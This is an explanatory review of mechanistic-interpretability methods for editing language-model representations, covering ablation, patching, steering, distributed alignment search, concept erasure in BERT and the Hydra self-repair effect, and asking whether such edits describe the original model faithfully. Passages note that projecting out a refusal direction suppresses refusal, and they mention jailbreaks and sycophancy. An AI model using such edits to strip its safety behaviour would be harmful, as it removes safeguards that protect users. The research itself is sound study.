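# Do explanations obtained by editing a model's representations describe the original model?

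## What it means to edit a model's representations, and what is inferred from it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. They can inspect the network's weights, but nobody can read an explanation off millions or billions of numbers, so they run experiments. They give the network an input, change a few of the numbers it computes along the way, and see what happens to the output. For example, suppose a language model normally continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If it stops doing so when a researcher removes one of its parts, the researcher infers that the part helped produce "Rome".

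The researcher has observed only the *edited model*, the network running with the change in place. The explanation is meant to describe the *original model*, the same network without the change, and it is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the original model produces its output. Edits can yield faithful explanations, but they can also yield false ones that look just as convincing. Whether an explanation is faithful depends largely on what state the edit creates inside the network and how much the researcher concludes from it.

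### Inside a transformer

Nearly all language models today are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case.

A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there. The running sum at a token is the *residual stream*, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one layer's step as

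z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_(l−1) is the sum before layer l, a_l is the combined output of the attention heads and m_l is the output of the MLP layer. Later layers take their input from this sum, so whatever a head adds at layer 3 is still available at layer 10 unless some other component cancels it.

After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and a token whose logit is d higher than another's is e^d times as probable.

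A *representation*, also called an activation or a state, is any vector that the model computes between its input and its output. Editing a representation means changing it while the model runs, without changing the weights.

### The indirect object task

An explanation is easier to judge when the task has an obvious solution to compare it with. A popular example is the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure finds it: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

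The usual measure of success is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56. At that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task, presumably because the right name needed a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

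Wang and colleagues then traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (12 layers with 12 heads each). Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name into the output. These roles closely match the simple procedure, and most of the evidence for them comes from edits.

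### Four edits on one small vector

As a small example, suppose a model's state is h = (2, 1, 3), and a researcher believes that the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) encodes whether a name has occurred before. Since v has length 1, the amount of h along v is the dot product h·v = 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 + 3×0 = 2.

*Erasure* removes that amount by projection:

h − (h·v)v = (2, 1, 3) − 2×(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3)

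Nothing remains along v, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

*Ablation* removes the contribution of a whole component, such as one attention head. The crudest method replaces the head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, and they point out that zero is an arbitrary value because later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a sort of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was passing on but keeps the information that it passes on a name. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt.

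*Patching* copies a state from a run that the researcher has picked for contrast. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. The researcher runs the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its states, runs the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" for comparison, and then runs the target prompt again with one state replaced by its counterpart from the source run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state carried information about the landmark. Copying the complete state is *whole-state patching*. A finer version, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines, replaces only the part that lies in a chosen subspace:

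h + PPᵀ(h_source − h)

The columns of P are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, and multiplying a vector by PPᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace. If v is the only column, the formula swaps only the component along v.

*Steering* adds a fixed direction at a chosen strength α:

h + αv

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a common method to compute the direction. It averages the residual stream over prompts that the model should refuse and subtracts the average over harmless prompts. Adding the resulting direction to the residual stream induces refusal, and the study also projects it out to suppress refusal.

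The edits give the following results for the small vector when the source state is (1, 3, 0), the average is (1, 2, 2), the output on the unrelated prompt is (3, −1, 1) and α = 4.

| Edit | New state | Amount along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2 |
| Erasure of v | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean ablation | (1, 2, 2) | 2.2 |
| Resample ablation | (3, −1, 1) | 1 |
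| Whole-state patching | (1, 3, 0) | 3 |
| Patching along v only | (2.6, 1.8, 3) | 3 |
| Steering, α = 4 | (4.4, 4.2, 3) | 6 |

Suppose that on real prompts the amount along v always falls between 1 and 3. Then erasure and steering have both produced a state that no real prompt produces. The state patched along v is harder to judge, because its amount of 3 is ordinary but the original model may never combine a 3 along v with the other numbers in h. How far edited states lie from natural ones has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the formulas alone.

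### Learning which part to patch

Patching a subspace requires knowing which one to patch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find it automatically.

The researcher starts with a hypothesis in the form of a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. Given 1, 3 and 5, the algorithm computes an intermediate sum of 4. If the researcher replaces that 4 with 9, the intermediate sum for 4, 5 and 6, the algorithm outputs 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also outputs 14 when the researcher patches the corresponding state, the hypothesis has passed one test. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share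 of such tests that the hypothesis passes.

DAS searches for the part of the state that plays the variable's role:

1. Rotate the state into a new set of coordinates.
2. Swap some of the rotated coordinates for those from the source run.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the two agree more often.

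The network's weights stay frozen throughout, and only the rotation changes.

Geiger and colleagues built a network small enough to check by hand that shows why the rotation helps. It computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden numbers and outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The first layer turns the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden number is a mixture of both inputs. On the input (0, 1), the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94. If a researcher replaces the first with its value from the run on (1, 1), which is 0.60, the sum is 1.54 and the network still outputs "false", although the algorithm outputs "true" when its first variable switches to "true". If the researcher instead undoes the 20-degree turn before swapping, each coordinate is one of the inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and reapplying the turn then produces the hidden state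 for (1, 1), with a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

A network was trained to judge whether the objects within each of two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS reached an IIA of 100% on this network, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%.

A subspace can have a perfect IIA without representing the variable it behaves like. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older transformer, after training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace that behaved, with an IIA of 100%, like a variable for whether one word entails another (*dog* entails *mammal*). When they searched inside the subspace, they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, each representing the identity of one word, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

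A search for edits with a predicted effect may also create the effect. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance. The search failed in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They present the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result seems at least as much a warning about using DAS on large models, which give the search far more room.

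### The case for trusting an edit

There is still a strong case for these experiments. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) notes that researchers can measure and manipulate a neural network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of brains, economies or the weather. The computation is deterministic, the code determines which variables depend on which, and no unmeasured outside influence can affect the result. A researcher can therefore run the same prompt with and without an edit and be certain that the edit caused any difference in the output. A drug trial can't provide this certainty, because the same patient can't take both the drug and the placebo at the same moment.

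The main alternative to editing a state is to read information from it without changing it. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the state, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Perhaps the biggest problem with this, which Davies and Khakzar (2024) identify in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, is that the probe's accuracy measures what a classifier can predict from the representation, not whether the model uses that information. The information may be a by-product that nothing later in the network depends on. An edit tests for dependence directly. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends both reading a variable out and steering along the same direction to see whether behaviour changes as expected, since either test alone is weaker.

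Editing a model's representations gives an exact answer to a causal question, which is different from the question probing addresses. It remains to be shown whether that answer is about the original model.

### The edited model is a different model

When a model runs without intervention, every state is a function of the states before it. McGrath and colleagues explain that an intervention replaces the function for one state with a constant, which cuts the state off from its causes and formally produces a new, modified model. Erasure, steering and partial patching leave the edited state partly dependent on earlier states, but they also replace the function the network learned with a different one. Geiger and colleagues (2023) write that each of their own partial patches "yields a new model".

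It helps to write the original model as

output = g(h(x))

where h(x) is the state at the edited place on prompt x, and g is everything the model computes from there on, with the states at other tokens held as they were. The edited run computes g(h′) for some new state h′. The edit leaves the later weights alone, so g(h′) is a true fact about the original model's later layers: given h′, this is what they output. To that extent the exactness carries over.

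However, an explanation of the original model concerns g at the states that prompts produce, and h′ may not be one of them. An unnatural state can activate a pathway through the later layers that no real input activates. Later components can also cancel part of an edit's effect, which makes the edited part look less important than it was. For example, when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, "backup" heads that do not normally move the name began moving it. In both cases, a correct measurement of the edited model misleads the researcher about the original one.

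### Control, use and real behaviour

How much this matters depends on the conclusion. Researchers draw at least three from edits, and they often word them alike.

The most modest inference is that the edit can control the output. Here the edited model is the right one to study, since anyone who steers a model in practice will run the edited one. The researcher still has to demonstrate the control, preferably on prompts that were not used to find the direction, because steering works unevenly, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) stresses.

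Editing a representation can change a model's output even if the original model doesn't use that representation to produce its output. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a state that has the same value on every possible input. Patching in its value from another run never changes anything, so the state cannot be how the model tells one prompt from another, yet steering it may change the output dramatically. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives a less artificial example, a direction that tracks how uncertain the model's prediction is. Steering along this direction may be an effective way to control the output even if the direction doesn't represent what the model has inferred about its input. The paper therefore calls for an independent reference, such as a network compiled from a known program, before anyone describes a steering direction as part of the mechanism.

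Patching between natural runs gives better evidence of use, but the result can depend on the direction of copying. Copying a component's state from a clean run, where the model performs the task, into a corrupted run, where it does not, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that a component can pass one test and fail the other, using a toy circuit in which component C responds only if A and B both do. Copying clean A into the corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but copying corrupted A into the clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, copying clean A restores the behaviour and copying corrupted A does not break it. *The Weight of Silence*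 (2026) lists further choices, such as how to corrupt the prompt and what to measure, that can change the conclusion even when the model and data stay the same.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the original model would behave like the edited one in some real situation. Suppose a steered model gives a dangerous answer. To infer that the untouched model might give it too, a researcher needs a prompt that naturally produces a state close to the steered one, or at least a good argument that such a prompt exists. Showing that the model uses a component is not enough. Knocking out the name movers may well show that GPT-2 small uses them, but no sentence deletes an attention head, so the damaged model's answers don't predict what the intact model will output on any sentence. Even for patching between natural runs, Heimersheim and Nanda limit the findings to the kinds of prompts the experiment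 covered.

Published claims easily shift from one of these conclusions to another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If an edit makes a model refuse, that supports the claim that intervening at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. That count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", and they blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. Some researchers make the distinction explicit. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language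 Models* presents its steering and erasure results as tests of whether the refusal directions are relevant, and states that they do not prove that refusal works through those directions.

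## Erasing a grammatical property from BERT

A linear probe can read a word's part of speech from BERT's final states with 92% accuracy, but BERT may not use that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by erasing the property from the states and measuring how well BERT could still predict words, the task it was trained to do. They inferred that BERT had been using the property if accuracy fell, and that the property contributed little to the prediction if accuracy stayed about the same.

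They ran this test on six properties: coarse part of speech (such as noun or verb), fine-grained part of speech, the word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, the type of named entity (such as person or place), whether the word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. In the main experiments, they erased each property from the output of BERT's last layer, so the only remaining step was converting that output into word scores.

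### Iterative nullspace projection

The first section's erasure formula removes one direction, but a property may be readable from many. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the states.
2. Project the states onto the classifier's nullspace, which removes everything the classifier relied on.
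3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Four made-up words, with numbers from an example in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), show what this can do. Suppose the first number in each word's state is 1 if the word is common and −1 if it is rare. The second number is the first plus 1 for nouns and minus 1 for verbs.

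| Word | Original state | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| Rare noun | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Common verb | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Rare verb | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |

The best first classifier subtracts the first number from the second, which gives 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is (−0.71, 0.71). The common noun, (1, 2), has a component of 0.71 in this direction, so its projection is (1, 2) − 0.71 × (−0.71, 0.71) = (1.5, 1.5).

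All four states now lie on a diagonal line, but the nouns are still higher on average. A classifier that answers "noun" above 1 and "verb" below gets three of the four words right. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes the diagonal and leaves nothing. INLP has now erased both the part of speech and whether the word is common. Any model that used only whether the word is common would now fail, and a researcher who looked only at its output would wrongly conclude that it had used the part of speech.

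### What happened to word prediction

In the first set of experiments, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT got about 94% of words right before any edit. The table gives its accuracy after each edit, in percent. The last column shows its accuracy in a control in which Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to BERT.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | After erasure | After removing random directions | After erasure, labels returned |
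|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is easy to read out but apparently unused. The probe finds the start of a phrase far more often than chance, yet erasing this information doesn't hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still have used it in an earlier layer.

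They also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with the effect of erasure (a rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because a test on six properties can detect only a very strong correlation. They acknowledge that the effects are also hard to rank, because one erasure removes 22 directions and another removes 738.

The positive result for part of speech looks more solid. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, erasing the coarse tags cut its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal cut it only to 54.6%. As one would expect, accuracy fell much more on determiners such as "the" (82% to 17%) and conjunctions (78% to 4%) than on nouns (43% to 34%). In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". A model without the information that the gap needs a function word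 would make this kind of mistake.

### What the controls rule out

Removing hundreds of directions from a state with 768 numbers may ruin word prediction whatever those directions encode. The random control measures this damage by removing the same number of directions, chosen without regard to the property. For grammatical relations, the random removal did nearly as much damage as the targeted one, leaving accuracy at 12.3% compared with 7.1%. With hidden words, accuracy was 4.67% after either edit, so that experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

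Erasing random directions can still be a lenient comparison, because it may remove much less of the state than erasing the property does. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which also erases properties from BERT, uses random erasures that remove as much energy as the real ones.

The other control tests whether the erasure removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues added the correct label to each erased state, as 32 extra numbers, and retrained the output layer. If the erasure had destroyed much else that word prediction needs, the label alone should not restore accuracy. For coarse part of speech, the label raised accuracy from 61.9% to 97.3%. Adding labels to intact states also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points, which is why the figure exceeds 94%. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only partly.

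This makes it unlikely that erasing the coarse tags destroyed a lot of other information beyond repair. However, the retrained output layer may have learned to work around damage that BERT's original layer could not handle, so the control cannot show that the missing part of speech caused the whole drop.

### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly what linear erasure requires. A linear classifier can't improve on a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state. It is therefore enough to make the averages coincide, and *least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the states:

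r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all states. W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that then correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original state.

In the four-word example, the nouns average (0, 1) and the verbs (0, −1). LEACE replaces each second number with the first, so both common words become (1, 1) and both rare words (−1, −1). No classifier of any kind can now tell the nouns from the verbs, but the states still show which words are common. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 3 for INLP.

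The difference is just as large in BERT, where LEACE removes 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses this information. Erasing it with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while erasing it with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, but only after comparing INLP's damage with that of random removal. Much of the raw effect at layer 6 was probably general damage.

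*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single projection, along the difference between the class averages, removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed other relations between words less.

However, even guaranteed linear erasure does not show how large the property's effect is. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that also equalises the class averages. Random erasure left the loss at 0.69. Since both methods remove all linear information about part of speech, the gap between 1.73 and 3.24 must come from other changes they made to the states. Such changes may also account for some of the rise to 1.73.

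### How the property can survive

LEACE rules out only linear recovery. Suppose two nouns have the states −2 and 2, and two verbs have −1 and 1. Both classes average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, yet the rule "noun if more than 1.5 away from zero" classifies every word correctly. Even the linear rule "noun if above 1.5" classifies three of the four correctly. This is possible because the theorem is about convex losses, such as the cross-entropy researchers usually use to train classifiers, and not about accuracy.

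Real representations also contain this sort of information. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

BERT's later layers are nonlinear too, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe can't find. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible. Probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. An erasure that leaves the output unchanged is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores a property, especially in an early layer. The phrase-boundary result is less vulnerable to this problem, since only a linear map to word scores follows the last layer.

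Information can also survive within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier may fail to recover gender across a whole dataset of biographies but still recover it among the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE's guarantee likewise covers the dataset as a whole, not each group in it. The model may also have used a property before the erasure. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), on image classifiers, notes that a visual cue can become almost unreadable to a linear probe and still influence the decision, because later computation has already incorporated it.

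### How other information can disappear

The opposite failure is more dangerous for amnesic probing because it produces a positive result. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use the wrong features even when the right ones suffice for perfect accuracy. Some common training methods favour the classifier with the widest margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. If a second feature agrees with the property on those examples, a classifier that also uses that feature has a wider margin. INLP then projects out a mixture of the property and the second feature.

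Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained so that using the property would not help them. One classifier, built on the BERT variant RoBERTa, predicted whether one sentence contradicts another. In the data, contradictions often contain negation words such as "nobody". They trained the classifier only on examples that were all alike in whether they contained negation, so detecting it could not improve the predictions. Erasing negation should therefore have left the classifier intact, but INLP reduced it to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Under amnesic probing, these drops would have counted as proof that the classifiers used the erased property.

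The random control probably wouldn't have caught this. Removing random directions rarely removes the feature that a classifier depends on, whereas INLP selects directions that correlate with it. Returning the labels is a better check, and the good recovery for coarse part of speech is some evidence that BERT's case was less severe. LEACE can have the same problem even though it doesn't train a probe, because it has to remove every average difference between the classes, including those that come from a correlated feature.

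### Measuring both failures

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) scored each failure in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. *Completeness* measures how fully an edit changes the target property, and *selectivity* measures how well it preserves other properties. They tested BERT's choice of verb in sentences like "The boy with the keys … the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The target property is the grammatical number (singular or plural) of "boy", and the property to preserve is the grammatical number of "keys".

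The scores come from *validation probes*, classifiers that play no part in the edit. Canby and colleagues trained them on separate sentences, balanced so that the number of one noun did not predict the number of the other. With d for the distance between two sets of probabilities, the scores are:

- Completeness of a replacement: 1 − d(probe output, certainty of the new value)
- Completeness of a removal: 1 − k/(k − 1) × d(probe output, equal probabilities)
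- Selectivity: 1 − d(output after the edit, output before) / m

Here k is the number of values the property can take and m is the largest possible change. For a property with two values, d is the difference in the probability of one of them. If a probe still gives "boy" an 80% probability of being singular after removal, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity.

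Canby and colleagues compared six methods. INLP and RLACE remove the property. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the state to the other side of their boundaries, from singular to plural or back. The other three, borrowed from research on adversarial attacks, change the state until a nonlinear probe reports the opposite value. These are the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

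| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

No method did well in every layer. The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Stronger settings generally made an edit more complete but less selective. Davies and Khakzar explain that this makes it hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the target property or from damage to other properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than BERT.

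INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers but differ greatly in completeness. Canby and colleagues think the problem is removal itself. BERT has processed many plural subjects, the opposite of singular ones, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so an erased state has no natural counterpart.

That also casts some doubt on the scores, because the validation probes were trained on natural states and may be unreliable on erased ones. A completeness of 0.33 could mean that the property is still there, or just that the probe responds oddly to erased states. Neither reading helps amnesic probing much, because the rest of BERT wasn't trained on erased states either. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, avoids the problem by using LEACE only for the symptoms of a disease. A symptom can be absent, but a person without one occupation usually has another,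 or none that the text mentions.

AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour, reducing BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings. This effect is hard to compare directly with that of removal methods, because a perfect replacement should make BERT choose the wrong verb every time, while a perfect removal should only make it guess.

### Erasing along natural directions

If unnatural states are the problem, an eraser could try to avoid them. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, assume that natural states occupy a small, structured region of the space and restrict each edit to directions in which natural states actually vary. Their method repeats three steps for each state:

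1. Train a nonlinear probe for the property and compute the direction in which its output changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest natural states and the main directions in which they differ from one another.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those directions, and reduce the state's component along it. Move the state by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

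The process runs for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes two directions in which the classes differ in spread, as when the nouns at −2 and 2 are more spread out than the verbs at −1 and 1.

Avitan and colleagues tested it on states from 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and three properties: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They defined *leakage* as the accuracy of a newly trained nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They measured collateral change as the accuracy a probe lost on one other property, such as profession when they erased gender.

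When collateral loss was limited to one point, adding MANCE reduced leakage from 19.1 points to 1.5 for LEACE and from 15.2 to 1.8 for INLP. With a three-point limit, MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of 39 combinations of model and property, and its leakage in those 37 averaged 0.0 points. A variant that could move states in any direction left 9.8 points of leakage and stayed within the limit in only 30 combinations. This supports restricting movement to natural directions, but the variant also lacked the individual cap on each step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

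Avitan and colleagues chose the best round by its scores on the test data, which favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has only one. A different probe might also find information that theirs missed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which presents another nonlinear eraser, checked its results with three additional families of probe. On a dataset of biographies, these probes recovered gender with accuracy only 0.6 to 3.1 points above guessing. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

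For explaining a model, the larger gap is that Avitan and colleagues did not feed the edited states back into the language models, so the MANCE results don't show whether any model uses gender or sycophancy to produce its output. Keeping edited states close to natural ones also changes what erasure can mean. For example, an edit that made every subject singular could leave all states natural, and no probe could recover which subjects had been plural. This would count as a perfect erasure, but BERT's output would then show how it handles singular subjects rather than how it behaves without information about number.

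## Removing an attention layer from Chinchilla 7B when later layers make up for the loss

Erasing a property requires finding the directions that encode it. Ablation doesn't, because it removes a component's entire output. However, the layers after the ablated component then receive a different input, and the resulting change in their output can hide the damage. McGrath and colleagues observed this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace those it loses.

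The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". They used resample ablation, replacing the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token, with that layer's output on another prompt. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they used replacements from 15 other prompts. They measured how far the logit of the model's original top answer fell.

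### Direct and total effects

That fall is the *total effect* of the ablation, because the rest of the network can change its outputs in response. The *direct effect* is the fall that would occur if every other component kept its output from the original run. It is easy to calculate because the final residual stream is a sum that includes each layer's output. Multiplying one layer's output by the matrix that turns the final sum into logits gives that layer's share of the answer's logit, as long as the model's final rescaling stays fixed.

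McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information. In an example from Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, so later changes must have restored 0.3.

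McGrath and colleagues traced the restoration to two changes in later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, and the last layers had few layers after them that could compensate. The compensation was also very predictable, explaining 92% of the variance in the downstream changes at layer 23, but this figure does not measure how complete it was.

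### Two networks with the same ablation result

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why this matters for explanations:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u, y is the output, and f is a later component. They ask which functions f would leave y unchanged when a researcher sets x to 0, and give two answers:

- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

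When u = 3, erasure gives an output of 3 − 3 = 0 before the ablation and 0 − 0 = 0 after it. Self-repair gives 3 + 0 = 3 before and 0 + 3 = 3 after. The total effect is zero in both cases. That is a fair description of x in the first network, where x has no net influence on the output, but not in the second, where x produces the original model's whole output and the later component takes over only when x is missing.

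A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant in the original model. The problem may be worst for the components researchers most want to find, since McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. They leave open whether to attribute the output to the original layer or to the layers that compensate for its removal.

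### Backup heads

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an earlier case of the same problem. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search on the damaged model and found eight backups. Four closely resembled the original name movers even before the knockout. The other four behaved differently, and two of them copied both names equally.

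Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout cannot explain every case, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla without it and the model's later layers still compensate. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components even without dropout, which would have a similar effect, but they have no direct evidence for this.

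### Rescaling and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text rather than a single task. They ablated individual attention heads in several models, using a million tokens of training data for most of the smaller models. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit of the correct token rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

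The first is layer normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

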